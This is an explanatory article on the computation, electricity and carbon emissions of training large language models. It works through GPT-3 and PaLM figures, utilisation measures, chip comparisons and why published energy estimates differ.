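# Scale and the energy used to train very large language models, from GPT-3 to PaLM and after

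## Large language models and the electricity used to train them

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. By picking one fragment, adding it to the passage and repeating the process, the program can write an essay, translate a sentence or answer a question. It learns to make these predictions from an enormous body of text rather than from rules written by hand. This learning stage, called training, runs on thousands of chips for weeks or months and uses a great deal of electricity.

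OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). Google announced PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, in April 2022. Training PaLM took about eight times as much computation as training GPT-3, but a little under three times as much electricity.

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. They start at roughly random values, and their final values determine what the model can do. Tokens are the words or parts of words that the model reads and predicts. In each training step, the model reads a batch of tokens and predicts what follows each one. The software then measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that should reduce it. GPT-3's batches held 3.2 million tokens at full size, so training on 300 billion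 tokens took somewhat more than 90,000 steps. The 300 billion tokens include repeats, since the model went through its copy of Wikipedia about 3.4 times but processed less than half of its largest collection of web pages.

A training run is the sequence of steps from random values to a usable model. Developers make many runs, most of them small experiments. The figures people quote for a model usually cover the final training run, which produces the released base model, but not the experiments before it or the tuning after it.

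### Counting the computation

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications, that go into training a model. A simple rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains why training takes about six operations per parameter per token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. Working backwards from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as much arithmetic, or another four operations.

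For GPT-3, the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Brown and colleagues get 3.14 × 10²³ by using the more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters. For PaLM, the rule gives 6 × 540 billion × 780 billion, or 2.53 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the value *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | PaLM (2022) | Increase |
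|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 540 billion | 3.1 times |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 780 billion | 2.6 times |
| Training compute | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.53 × 10²⁴ FLOP | about 8 times |

So the growth in parameters accounts for only part of the eightfold rise. Google also trained its model on far more text.

The rule leaves out attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to the ones before it. Brown and colleagues estimated that attention made up less than 10% of the total computation for the models they compared. The rule also assumes a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, as GPT-3 and PaLM do. A sparse model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only those should be counted. Google's sparse model GLaM has seven times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses at most 95 billion of them, about 8%, on any one token.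 A model's total parameter count can therefore be a very poor guide to its energy use.

The energy section of OpenAI's GPT-3 paper gives the amount of computation used in training, but not the electricity. It puts training at several thousand petaflop/s-days, compared with tens for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of its predecessor, GPT-2. A petaflop/s-day is a unit of computation equal to a thousand trillion operations per second sustained for a day. Converting this to electricity requires information about the chips and the building that houses them.

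### From computation to electricity and carbon

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, measured in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time. A chip that draws 400 watts uses 0.4 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in an hour and 9.6 kWh in a day. One megawatt-hour (MWh) is 1,000 kWh. The average American home bought 10,791 kWh in 2022, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *How much electricity does an American home use?*, so one MWh would run such a home for just under five weeks.

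The distinction between power and energy matters because a data centre's power draw affects whether the local grid can supply it. The energy used by a training run also depends on how long the run lasts, so a modest cluster running for half a year can use more energy than a huge one running for a fortnight.

The chips in question are accelerators, built for machine-learning arithmetic. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s, graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia, and Google trained PaLM on 6,144 of its own TPU v4 chips. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, most of them Google staff, set out the standard calculation:

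training energy = hours × accelerators × average power per accelerator × PUE

"Average power" here includes each accelerator's share of the power used by the rest of the server, such as memory and network links. The last factor, power usage effectiveness (PUE), is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. It accounts for cooling and the losses in converting voltage. Patterson and colleagues give an industry average of 1.58 for 2020 and about 1.10 for the large cloud companies, so this overhead added 58% to the computing equipment's energy use at an average site and about 10% at a large cloud company's.

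In a hypothetical training run, 1,000 accelerators drawing 400 watts each for 30 days would use 288 MWh. With a PUE of 1.10, the run would take 317 MWh in total, about what 29 American homes use in a year. With a PUE of 1.58, it would take 455 MWh. Real runs were larger. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in a Microsoft data centre, and Patterson and colleagues put the training energy at roughly 0.012% of the 10.8 million MWh that Microsoft consumed in 2020. That is about 1,300 MWh, or a year's electricity for 120 homes.

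Training compute does not appear in this formula, but it sits behind the first two terms. The number of accelerator-hours depends on how much arithmetic there is to do and how fast each chip gets through it. No chip works at its peak speed throughout, since it spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a run achieves. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, Google's announcement of the model, reported 57.8% for PaLM, the highest at that scale up to then. Substituting for the hours gives:

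training energy = training compute × (average power × PUE) ÷ (peak speed × utilisation)

The terms after the first multiplication sign give the energy per operation, which is a few picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per FLOP for modern accelerators. If the chips in the invented run have a peak of 200 trillion operations a second and reach half of it, they perform 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP in the 30 days, at 4.4 picojoules each. Compute can rise eightfold without an eightfold rise in electricity use if the energy per operation falls. Chips that do more arithmetic per watt lower it, as do software that keeps the chips busier and buildings that waste less energy on cooling.

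The step to carbon is one more multiplication:

emissions = training energy × carbon intensity

Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per unit of electricity, measured in kilograms of CO2 equivalent per kWh (numerically the same as tonnes per MWh). Patterson and colleagues use 0.429 for the average data centre in 2020 and 0.088 for Google's site in Oklahoma. The invented run would emit about 136 tonnes at the first value and 28 at the second, using the same amount of electricity. These are gross emissions, before a company subtracts any renewable energy it has bought elsewhere. Since a change of site can cut emissions fivefold, a fall in reported emissions does not by itself show that training has become more efficient. Energy is therefore the better measure for comparing successive models.

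### Why developers expected larger models to be better

In January 2020, a few months before GPT-3, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the results of training many language models of very different sizes, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters. They tracked the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, and found that it fell along a smooth curve as parameters, data or compute increased. For parameters, with enough data, the curve is a power law:

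loss = (constant ÷ parameters)^0.076

Each doubling of the parameters cuts the loss by about 5% (a factor of 2^−0.076, or 0.95). The trends held over more than six orders of magnitude with no sign of flattening at the top, and Kaplan and colleagues expected larger models to perform better than existing ones. Their results also implied that most additional compute should go toward making the model larger. With ten times the compute, a model should have about 5.5 times the parameters and train on only 1.8 times the tokens. GPT-3 was in large part a bet that the trend would continue, as it was more than a hundred times the size of the largest model used to establish it. The GPT-3 paper's list of contributions credits Kaplan and McCandlish with the initial prediction that a giant model would keep improving, and with helping to guide how large to make the model and its dataset. GPT-3's loss was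 close to what the trend predicted.

These gains require large increases in scale, though. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the small exponents as a case of diminishing returns, and the exponent for compute is even smaller, at 0.05. Under that law, an eightfold increase in compute, the step from GPT-3 to PaLM, lowers the loss by about 10%. Developers had some reason to think that a modest drop in loss could bring a larger improvement in ability. Small versions of GPT-3 could hardly do three-digit addition, but the 13-billion-parameter version could. Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such jumps, including one on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it when shown a single example, but PaLM did. They could not predict where the next jump would come, so training a larger model was partly a gamble on abilities that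 nobody had yet seen.

The advice to use additional compute mainly for larger models turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, Google's sister company, and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to the earlier experiments, which used one learning-rate schedule (the plan for shrinking adjustments during training) for runs of every length and so made shorter runs look worse than they needed to. To test their result, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, a model four times its size, and beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests.

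Hoffmann and colleagues published their paper in March 2022, a month before Google announced PaLM. Chinchilla had 20 training tokens for every parameter. GPT-3 had 1.7 and PaLM 1.4, so by this measure PaLM was slightly further than GPT-3 from the best use of its compute. Hoffmann and colleagues did not dispute that more compute lowers the loss, but they showed that researchers had been training models with too many parameters for the compute they used.

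### What critics mean by "scale at all costs"

The phrase "scale at all costs" comes from critics of the industry. In *Empire of AI*, a 2025 Democracy Now! interview named after her book on OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao described "Silicon Valley's scale-at-all-costs approach to AI development", meaning the decision to enlarge the training data and the computers enormously when other ways of making progress were available. In an interview with Drilled, a climate news outlet, she called the approach an ideology and pointed to small, task-specific systems as the alternative. The podcast host Marx (2025), in *We All Suffer from OpenAI's Pursuit of Scale*, attributes the goal to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in nearly the same words. The researchers Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2025) write of a "bigger-is-better" paradigm and reject the assumption that every interesting problem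 needs a large model.

In *PaLM* (2023), AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that monitors automated systems, makes a more specific complaint about Google's model. It accepts that Google had probably made training more efficient, but asks why the company used the improvement only to build a bigger model when it could have trained a smaller but still capable one on less energy.

The label "at all costs" stands for two habits that evidence can bear on: treating a larger model as the default way to make progress, and using gains in efficiency to increase size instead of to lower consumption. It is not literally true, because no company has an unlimited budget and all of them care what a training run costs. "Larger" has to cover compute as well as parameters. Google's 2023 report on PaLM 2, in a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2023), describes a model that is significantly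 smaller than PaLM but took more compute to train. Counting only parameters would make that look like restraint.

Developers describe their models in terms of efficiency as well as scale. Narang and Chowdhery, announcing PaLM, wrote of "pushing the limits of model scale", but they also presented it as efficiently trained and as a step towards systems that work with "remarkable efficiency". Brown and colleagues wrote that the field should be mindful of the resources such models use, and argued for spreading the energy of training over everything the model later does. They estimated that GPT-3 could generate a hundred pages of text using about 0.4 kWh.

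## Training energy from GPT-3 to PaLM

According to the best available figures, training GPT-3 used 1,287 MWh and training PaLM used about 3,500 MWh, roughly a year's electricity for 325 American homes. Both totals are calculated by multiplying chip-hours by power and data-centre overhead, not measured with an electricity meter. Their reliability depends on where each input came from, and the inputs for the two models differ in quality.

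### GPT-3: 1,287 MWh

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) used measurements from OpenAI to calculate the electricity used to train GPT-3, a figure missing from OpenAI's own paper. OpenAI's V100 chips each ran at 24.6 trillion operations a second (24.6 TFLOP/s) and drew 330 watts, in a Microsoft data centre with a PUE of 1.10. The 330 watts include each chip's share of the power used by the rest of the server, so the figure can exceed Nvidia's 300-watt rating for the chip alone.

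The calculation runs as follows:

3.14 × 10²³ FLOP ÷ 24.6 × 10¹² FLOP per second = 1.28 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or 3.55 million chip-hours

3.55 million chip-hours × 330 watts = 1,170 MWh

1,170 MWh × 1.10 = 1,287 MWh

Patterson and colleagues also express the chip-hours as 10,000 chips running for 14.8 days, which makes the run seem better documented than it is. They took the 10,000 from an Nvidia press release, then calculated how long that many chips would need at 24.6 TFLOP/s. The number of chips doesn't affect the energy estimate because, as they point out, a tenth as many chips running for ten times as long would use the same energy.

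Nobody outside OpenAI and Microsoft knows how long the GPT-3 run took. The figure of 14.8 days would be right only if every chip worked at its measured speed from the first step to the last, with no crashes, restarts or waiting, so training GPT-3 probably used more than 1,287 MWh.

### PaLM: about 3,500 MWh

Google disclosed the chip-hours used to train PaLM. Smith and Geach (2023) quote Google's paper in *Astronomia ex machina*, a review of neural networks in astronomy. The company used 6,144 TPU v4 chips for 1,200 hours and 3,072 chips for 336 hours, "including some downtime and repeated steps", and measured a system power of 378.5 watts per chip. Training took 64 days if the two stretches ran one after the other. Heim, who writes on the governance of computing power, calculates a total of 8,404,992 chip-hours from these figures.

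(6,144 × 1,200) + (3,072 × 336) = 8.40 million chip-hours

8.40 million chip-hours × 378.5 watts = 3,180 MWh

3,180 MWh × 1.10 = about 3,500 MWh

Smith and Geach's estimate for PaLM, 3,180 MWh, excludes overhead. Their estimate for GPT-3, 933 MWh, also excludes overhead and uses the chip's rated power. The PUE of 1.10 in the last line is an assumption, though a fairly safe one. Gupta and Sapozhnikov (2022), in *Google Cloud unveils world's largest publicly available ML hub*, give 1.10 as the twelve-month average for Google's Oklahoma data centre, where the company trained PaLM. Google's paper on its sparse model, *GLaM* (2021), gives 1.11 for August and September 2021. Any value between 1.08 and 1.12 would put PaLM's total between 3,440 and 3,560 MWh, which would not affect what follows.

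PaLM's figure of 378.5 watts per chip also looks plausible. *GLaM* reports 326 watts per TPU v4, measured on the same basis. PaLM's chips drew 16% more, a modest difference given that the model and software set-up were different.

| | GPT-3 | PaLM |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Nvidia V100 | Google TPU v4 |
| Chip-hours | 3.55 million (calculated) | 8.40 million (reported) |
| Power per chip | 330 W (measured) | 378.5 W (measured) |
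| PUE | 1.10 (from OpenAI) | 1.10 (assumed) |
| Training energy | 1,287 MWh | about 3,500 MWh |
| Training compute | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.53 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Energy per operation | 14.8 picojoules | 5.0 picojoules |

PaLM used more energy than GPT-3 because its training run lasted much longer, not because it drew more power. Its 6,144 chips, at 378.5 watts each, drew about 2.6 megawatts with overhead. If OpenAI did use 10,000 V100s for GPT-3, they drew about 3.6 megawatts.

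### Where the saving came from

Training PaLM took about 8 times the compute and 2.7 times the energy of training GPT-3, so the energy per operation fell to about a third. At GPT-3's 14.8 picojoules per operation, training PaLM would have taken about 10,400 MWh.

For GPT-3, power including overhead divided by speed is 330 W × 1.10 ÷ 24.6 TFLOP/s. PaLM used 2.53 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 8.40 million chip-hours, an average of about 83.5 TFLOP/s per chip, so the same calculation is 378.5 W × 1.10 ÷ 83.5 TFLOP/s.

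The whole gain therefore came from speed. Each TPU v4 did 3.4 times as much useful work per hour as each V100 while drawing 15% more power, so it did just under 3 times as much work per unit of energy. Data-centre efficiency did not add to the gain, because Microsoft's data centre was already as efficient as Google's was assumed to be.

The speed gain came partly from higher peak throughput and partly from higher utilisation. The V100 peaks at 125 TFLOP/s. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023), Google's technical account of the chip, gives a peak of 275 TFLOP/s for the TPU v4.

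| | GPT-3 | PaLM | Effect on energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed per chip | 125 TFLOP/s | 275 TFLOP/s | divides it by 2.2 |
| Share of peak, over all counted hours | 20% | 30% | divides it by 1.5 |
| Power per chip | 330 W | 378.5 W | multiplies it by 1.15 |
| PUE | 1.10 | 1.10 | none |
| Combined | | | divides it by about 3 |

Differences in the hardware's peak speed and power together account for a factor of about 1.9. The remaining factor of 1.5 came from keeping the chips busier.

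### Why PaLM's utilisation was 57.8%, 46% and 30%

The 30% utilisation in that table is well below the figures Google reported. Narang and Chowdhery gave 57.8% when they announced the model, and Google's *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4* gives 46%. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things.

The 57.8% is hardware FLOPs utilisation, which counts every operation the chips perform, while the 46% is model FLOPs utilisation, which counts only the operations that the model's mathematics requires. The backward calculation in each training step needs the intermediate results of the forward one, called activations, but a large model produces more activations than the chips can comfortably hold in memory. The software therefore discards many of them and recomputes them when needed, and only the hardware figure includes this repeated work.

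Repeating the whole forward calculation adds two operations per parameter per token to the usual six, which is a third more arithmetic. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) reports that in practice it adds 30–40% to the computing time. PaLM's chips performed about 25% more arithmetic than the model required (57.8 ÷ 46.2), so Google must have repeated much of the forward calculation.

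Model FLOPs utilisation is a better measure for energy than hardware FLOPs utilisation, because a developer can raise the latter by recomputing more, without finishing any sooner or using any less electricity. The method in *Reducing Activation Recomputation* recomputes only the activations that take up a lot of memory but need little arithmetic. On a 530-billion-parameter model, almost PaLM's size, it reached a hardware utilisation of 57.0%, slightly below PaLM's, but a model utilisation of 56.0%, ten points above PaLM's. That test used 280 of Nvidia's A100 chips and timed individual training steps rather than a full run. With 2,240 chips, model utilisation fell only to 54.2%.

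Google's comparison puts other large models of the period well below PaLM by this measure:

| Model | Chips | Model FLOPs utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | V100 | 21% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (535 billion parameters) | 2,240 A100 | 30% |
| Gopher | 4,096 TPU v3 | 32% |
| PaLM | 6,144 TPU v4 | 46% |

Google cautions that PaLM's score is not directly comparable with those of models built in the standard way, because PaLM's design lets the chips compute the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer at the same time instead of in sequence. Some of the gain from keeping chips busy therefore came from changing the model to suit them. Software also mattered a great deal. Megatron-Turing NLG reached 30%, while the recomputation method later reached 54% on the same number of A100s with a model of nearly the same size.

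Even 46% is much more than 30%, and this difference comes from lost time. Leon Ericsson's 2023 blog summary of the PaLM paper gives the training speed as 238,300 tokens a second. Multiplying that by six operations per parameter and 540 billion parameters, then dividing by 6,144 chips, gives about 126 TFLOP/s per chip, or 46% of the peak. The reported utilisation therefore measures the speed of the full set of chips while training was progressing.

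At that pace, training on 780 billion tokens takes 909 hours, or 38 days, which on 6,144 chips is 5.59 million chip-hours. Google used 8.40 million chip-hours for PaLM, so training at the reported speed accounts for only two-thirds of the total.

Downtime and repeated steps account for at least part of this. In a large training run, all the chips work on the same step together, so if one machine fails, the others have to stop. Jouppi and colleagues call this "everything-must-work" computing. The software periodically saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and after a failure the run resumes from the last checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. Each host computer in a TPU v4 machine serves four chips, so PaLM's 6,144 chips needed 1,536 hosts. If each host were available 99.9% of the time and failures were independent, all 1,536 would be up together only about a fifth of the time.

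Google designed its TPU v4 machines so that operators can replace a failed block of chips with a working one. A full machine, or pod, has 4,096 chips in blocks of 64, and optical switches can connect the blocks in almost any arrangement. Google trained PaLM on 3,072 chips in each of two pods, which would leave a quarter of each pod free. The switches shorten interruptions, but any work done since the last checkpoint is still lost. They use less than 3% of the system's power.

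Google has not said how the lost third of PaLM's chip time divides between idle chips and repeated work, or whether training was slower during the 336 hours on 3,072 chips. Jouppi and colleagues write that PaLM sustained 57.8% of peak performance over 50 days. At that pace, the chips would have processed more than a trillion tokens in 50 days, but PaLM was trained on 780 billion. The claim can therefore be true only if the chips spent much of the time repeating work.

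How the lost chip-hours divide between repeated steps and idle time has little effect on the energy total. Repeated steps use full power, but idle chips use less. A TPU v4 and its memory draw 90 watts when idle and 170 watts on average in production. If every lost chip-hour had been idle and drawn 80 watts less, PaLM's total would fall by about 250 MWh, or 7%.

Lost time has a larger effect on the comparison with GPT-3, whose 1,287 MWh includes none. Excluding it for PaLM as well lowers PaLM's energy to about 2,330 MWh, or 1.8 times GPT-3's, and its energy per operation to 3.3 picojoules. The improvement is then about 4.5-fold instead of threefold. The threefold figure is cautious because it includes time lost to interruptions for PaLM but not for GPT-3. Adding lost time to GPT-3's total would require a record that OpenAI has never published.

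Developers still lose time to restarts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training set-up on Nvidia's B300 chips that reached 21% model utilisation at a steady pace but averaged only 18%, because the software took time to regain speed after each restart. The 21% matches Google's figure for GPT-3, but on a chip with a peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s it means about 470 TFLOP/s, roughly 19 times the speed of OpenAI's V100s. A new chip can therefore do far more work per hour than an old one even when its utilisation is much lower.

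### The TPU v4 and its rivals

The V100 dates from 2017 and the TPU v4 from 2020, so part of PaLM's advantage came from newer hardware. Comparisons with two other chips help separate the effect of the chips' age from that of Google's design.

On Google's production programs, the TPU v4 was 2.1 times as fast as its predecessor, the TPU v3, and did 2.7 times as much work per watt. Jouppi and colleagues attribute about 40% of the gain per watt to a finer manufacturing process (7 nanometres instead of 16) and the rest to design, such as switching off idle parts of the chip. They left large language models out of this comparison because Google had not optimised them for the TPU v3. The 2.7 is therefore an average over other programs, such as image recognition and advertisement ranking, and the ratio might have been different for training a model like PaLM.

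Nvidia's A100 is the fairer rival, since it also went into use in 2020 and comes from a 7-nanometre process. It has the higher peak, at 312 TFLOP/s against 275. Jouppi and colleagues nevertheless found the TPU v4 faster on two tests from MLPerf, an industry benchmark, and measured lower power in both:

| Test | Speed of TPU v4 relative to A100 | Power of A100 | Power of TPU v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
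| BERT (language) | 1.15 times | 380 W | 197 W |
| ResNet (images) | 1.67 times | 273 W | 206 W |

Multiplying the speed ratio by the power ratio gives about 2.2 times as much work per unit of energy in each case. This estimate is rough, because the speeds come from systems of about 4,000 chips and the power readings from systems of 64. The readings also cover only the chip and its memory, while PaLM's 378.5 watts include the rest of the server. By these figures, the chip accounts for only around half of the power a training run uses, so a twofold advantage at the chip shrinks once the rest of the system is included. BERT is also far smaller than PaLM, and all of these measurements come from the company that makes the TPU.

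Jouppi and colleagues suggest possible reasons for the TPU v4's lower power. Moving data around a chip takes energy, and the TPU v4 moves less data than the A100. Its multipliers form grids of 128 by 128, so each number fetched from memory is used in 128 multiplications, compared with four in the A100. The TPU v4 also has four times as much on-chip memory, so it fetches data from external memory less often. A third chip in the comparison, from the British company Graphcore, was more than four times slower than the TPU v4 in systems of 256 chips, although its peak speed was only 9% lower.

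Peak speed is a poor guide to energy use for the same reason. The V100's peak arithmetic per watt is 1.5 times the TPU v3's, but in the large language models that Patterson and colleagues measured, the TPU v3 did twice as much arithmetic per watt as the V100. The way engineers divide a model among the chips can matter as much as the choice of chip. Using an automatic search for the best division across 512 TPU v4s, Jouppi and colleagues made one large language model run 2.3 times as fast as it did with a novice's arrangement. They made GPT-3's design run 1.2 times as fast as it did with an expert's arrangement. If the power per chip stays about the same, these speedups reduce the energy per operation in proportion.

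Later chips have continued the trend. Google (2025) reports that Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU, is nearly 30 times as power-efficient as its first Cloud TPU, from 2018. Huang and Patterson (2026), also of Google, report that the TPU v5p causes about 3.7 times as much greenhouse gas per unit of computation as Ironwood, counting both manufacture and electricity use.

### Less carbon from more electricity

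Training Google's PaLM emitted about 271 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, AlgorithmWatch reports. Although PaLM is three times the size of GPT-3 and took nearly three times as much electricity to train, its emissions were about half the 552 tonnes estimated for GPT-3.

The electricity supply explains the contrast. Patterson and colleagues calculated GPT-3's emissions as 1,287 MWh at 0.429 kg per kWh, the average for the American grid. Dividing PaLM's 271 tonnes by 3,500 MWh gives 0.078 kg per kWh, five and a half times less. Exchanging the two supplies shows how much this matters:

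| | At 0.429 kg per kWh | At 0.078 kg per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 552 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| PaLM | about 1,500 tonnes | 271 tonnes |

On GPT-3's assumed grid, PaLM would have emitted about 1,500 tonnes. Smith and Geach get 1,400 for the same case because they leave out the data centre's overhead. If both models used the same power supply, PaLM would emit 2.7 times as much as GPT-3 because it used 2.7 times as much energy. Without more efficient chips, the increase would have been eightfold. Emissions fell from 552 tonnes for GPT-3 to 271 for PaLM entirely because of the source of the power.

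The two carbon intensities also come from different methods. For GPT-3, Patterson and colleagues used the national average because they had no figure for Microsoft's site. The site's carbon intensity could be very different, so the 552-tonne estimate could be far off even if the 1,287 MWh figure is exact.

PaLM's 0.078 falls between two values that Google has published for Oklahoma, 0.088 in *GLaM* and 0.074 in Jouppi and colleagues' paper. Both are net values, meaning Google has already subtracted the clean energy it buys. It counts a purchase only if the power enters the same local grid in the same hour as the data centre uses it. The usual corporate accounting rule is less strict. Patterson and colleagues explain that it lets a company offset electricity it uses in Georgia in July with wind power it buys in Montana in November. Since 2017, Google has bought enough renewable energy to match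 its annual consumption, so PaLM's emissions would be zero under the looser rule.

Even the strict rule greatly changes the result. At Google's data centre in Iowa, the local grid emitted 0.478 kg per kWh in December 2020, more than the national average. After subtracting the wind power it had bought, Google reported 0.080. If a similar gap existed in Oklahoma, most of PaLM's apparent advantage in carbon came from Google's contracts with wind farms. Those contracts may well have led to new wind farms, which would benefit the climate, but they did not reduce the 3,500 MWh used to train PaLM.

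## Whether the reported energy figures can be compared

Published estimates of the electricity used to train GPT-3 range from 189 to 1,287 MWh. They describe the same training run and start from the same count of operations, so the sevenfold spread comes entirely from differences in method. Because this spread is much larger than the 2.7-fold difference between GPT-3 and PaLM, a reader needs to know how each figure was obtained before comparing the energy of two models.

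### What two figures have to share

Two energy figures can be compared only if they have the same system boundary, meaning that they cover the same equipment and activities. Some estimates include only the accelerators, while others add the processors, memory and network equipment around them. Anthony, Kanding and Selvan (2020), in *Carbontracker*, measured a machine with one Nvidia graphics card and two Intel processors while it trained small medical-imaging models, and found that the graphics card used only 50–60% of the energy. The boundary also determines which training runs count. Meta estimated that the final training run of its largest LLaMA model used 449 MWh, while developing the whole LLaMA family used about 2,638 MWh.

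The power figure can be measured on the run itself, measured on another run, or taken from the chip's rated maximum. The rating can be too low or too high, depending on the chip. GPT-3's V100s drew a tenth more than their rating, counting the rest of the server. Google's TPU v3 is rated at 450 watts, but Patterson and colleagues measured an average of 283 watts across four large models, again including the rest of the server. They explain that Nvidia's chips adjust their speed and voltage and so run close to their limit, which the TPUs of that period could not do. Comparing the two chips by their ratings would therefore understate the V100's power draw relative to the TPU v3's by a factor of about 1.75.

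Utilisation matters when an estimator doesn't know how long the chips ran and has to assume their speed. If the chips ran at half the assumed speed, the estimate is half the true energy. Estimates based on recorded chip-hours avoid this problem.

Energy estimates need to use the PUE of the data centre where the model was trained. Anthony and colleagues' software, which tracks energy while a model trains, at first multiplied every reading by 1.58, the world average PUE for 2018, and later by 1.67, the average for 2019. With the later value, a user in a data centre with a PUE of 1.10 would get a result about 50% too high. Emissions figures are comparable only if they also use the same accounting method, since companies can calculate the carbon from the same electricity in several ways.

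In *Position*, Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026) take another condition from industrial life cycle assessment, the standard method for adding up a product's environmental impacts. Two figures should refer to the same functional unit, meaning the same amount of the same service. This condition is hard to meet for training, because PaLM can do things that GPT-3 cannot. The 2.7-fold difference in their training energy accurately compares what the two runs consumed, but not the energy needed to produce equivalent models. Energy per operation avoids this problem by comparing only the arithmetic, but it does not measure how much a user gains from each operation.

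### Three estimates for GPT-3

Anthony and colleagues published their estimate for GPT-3 in 2020, before anyone outside OpenAI had measurements from the training run. They divided the run's 3.14 × 10²³ operations by 130 trillion operations per second, the peak speed of the fastest version of the V100. That gives about 28,000 chip-days, or 310 chips working for 90 days. They multiplied this by the chip's rated power and by the PUE Microsoft gave in 2015 for its new data centres. Smith and Geach also used rated figures, while Patterson and colleagues had OpenAI's measurements.

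| | Anthony and colleagues | Smith and Geach | Patterson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 130 TFLOP/s (peak) | 28 TFLOP/s (rated) | 24.6 TFLOP/s (measured) |
| Chip-hours | 0.67 million | 3.11 million | 3.55 million |
| Power per chip | 250 W (rated) | 300 W (rated) | 330 W (measured, with server) |
| PUE | 1.125 | none | 1.10 |
| Training energy | 189 MWh | 933 MWh | 1,287 MWh |

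Replacing the assumptions one at a time with OpenAI's values shows where each gap comes from:

| Value replaced | Starting from 189 MWh | Starting from 933 MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | × 5.28, to about 1,000 MWh | × 1.14, to about 1,060 MWh |
| Power | × 1.32, to about 1,320 MWh | × 1.10, to about 1,170 MWh |
| PUE | × 0.98, to 1,287 MWh | × 1.10, to 1,287 MWh |

Most of the gap between 189 and 1,287 MWh comes from the assumed speed of the chips. Anthony and colleagues in effect assumed that the chips ran at their peak speed, but they reached only about a fifth of it. The estimate also left out CPUs and memory, although the group's own experiments had shown how much energy those use. Its PUE was slightly too high, which offset very little of the underestimate.

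"Carbontracker" (2020) estimated that training GPT-3 might emit "up to" 85 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. That figure was close to a minimum, because the estimate is based on the assumptions that every chip worked at full speed and that nothing else in the server drew power. Patterson and colleagues estimated 552 tonnes, six and a half times as much. They used a nearly identical carbon intensity, so the difference comes almost entirely from the energy estimates.

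Smith and Geach came much closer, partly by luck. The V100 has special circuits for multiplying matrices, which peak at about 125 trillion operations a second, and ordinary circuits that are far slower. Smith and Geach used 28 trillion, which appears to be the rating of the ordinary circuits for 16-bit arithmetic but happens to be near the speed OpenAI got from the special circuits at low utilisation. (Their printed formula mistakenly has 2.8 trillion, but their result follows only from 28 trillion.) Speed, power and overhead each contribute between 10% and 14% to the remaining gap. Smith and Geach call their emissions figure a lower limit and say they left out processor power and cooling, among other things.

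A careful outsider could calculate two of the three estimates of GPT-3's training energy from published specifications. The third, 1,287 MWh, comes from applying the same formula to measured inputs. Only the inputs differ, so the estimates do not conflict, and averaging them would make no sense.

Online calculators face the same difficulty. Patterson and colleagues tested two of them on models whose energy use they had measured. One calculator gave emissions between 0.53 and 1.64 times the measured values, and the other between 0.91 and 2.42 times. For Google's chatbot Meena, the makers of the second calculator had published an estimate of 164 tonnes, but their tool later returned 85. Patterson and colleagues' figure was 96. Errors of this size could easily reverse the order of two models that differ by a factor of two, though they would not hide the difference between a small research model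 and GPT-3.

### LaMDA and its borrowed power figure

LaMDA is a conversational model with 137 billion parameters that Google described in early 2022, shortly before PaLM. Google trained it on 1,024 TPU v3 chips for 57.7 days and reported using 451 MWh. The chip-hours and the PUE of 1.10 are Google's own, but the power figure of 289 watts per chip comes from measurements of Meena.

57.7 days × 24 hours × 1,024 chips = 1.42 million chip-hours

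1.42 million chip-hours × 289 watts × 1.10 = 451 MWh

Patterson and colleagues consider it acceptable to borrow a power figure from another model, and suggest averaging the power of several similar ones. Their measurements of four models on the TPU v3 give an idea of the error. Those models drew between 245 and 310 watts per chip, which would put LaMDA's training energy between about 380 and 480 MWh.

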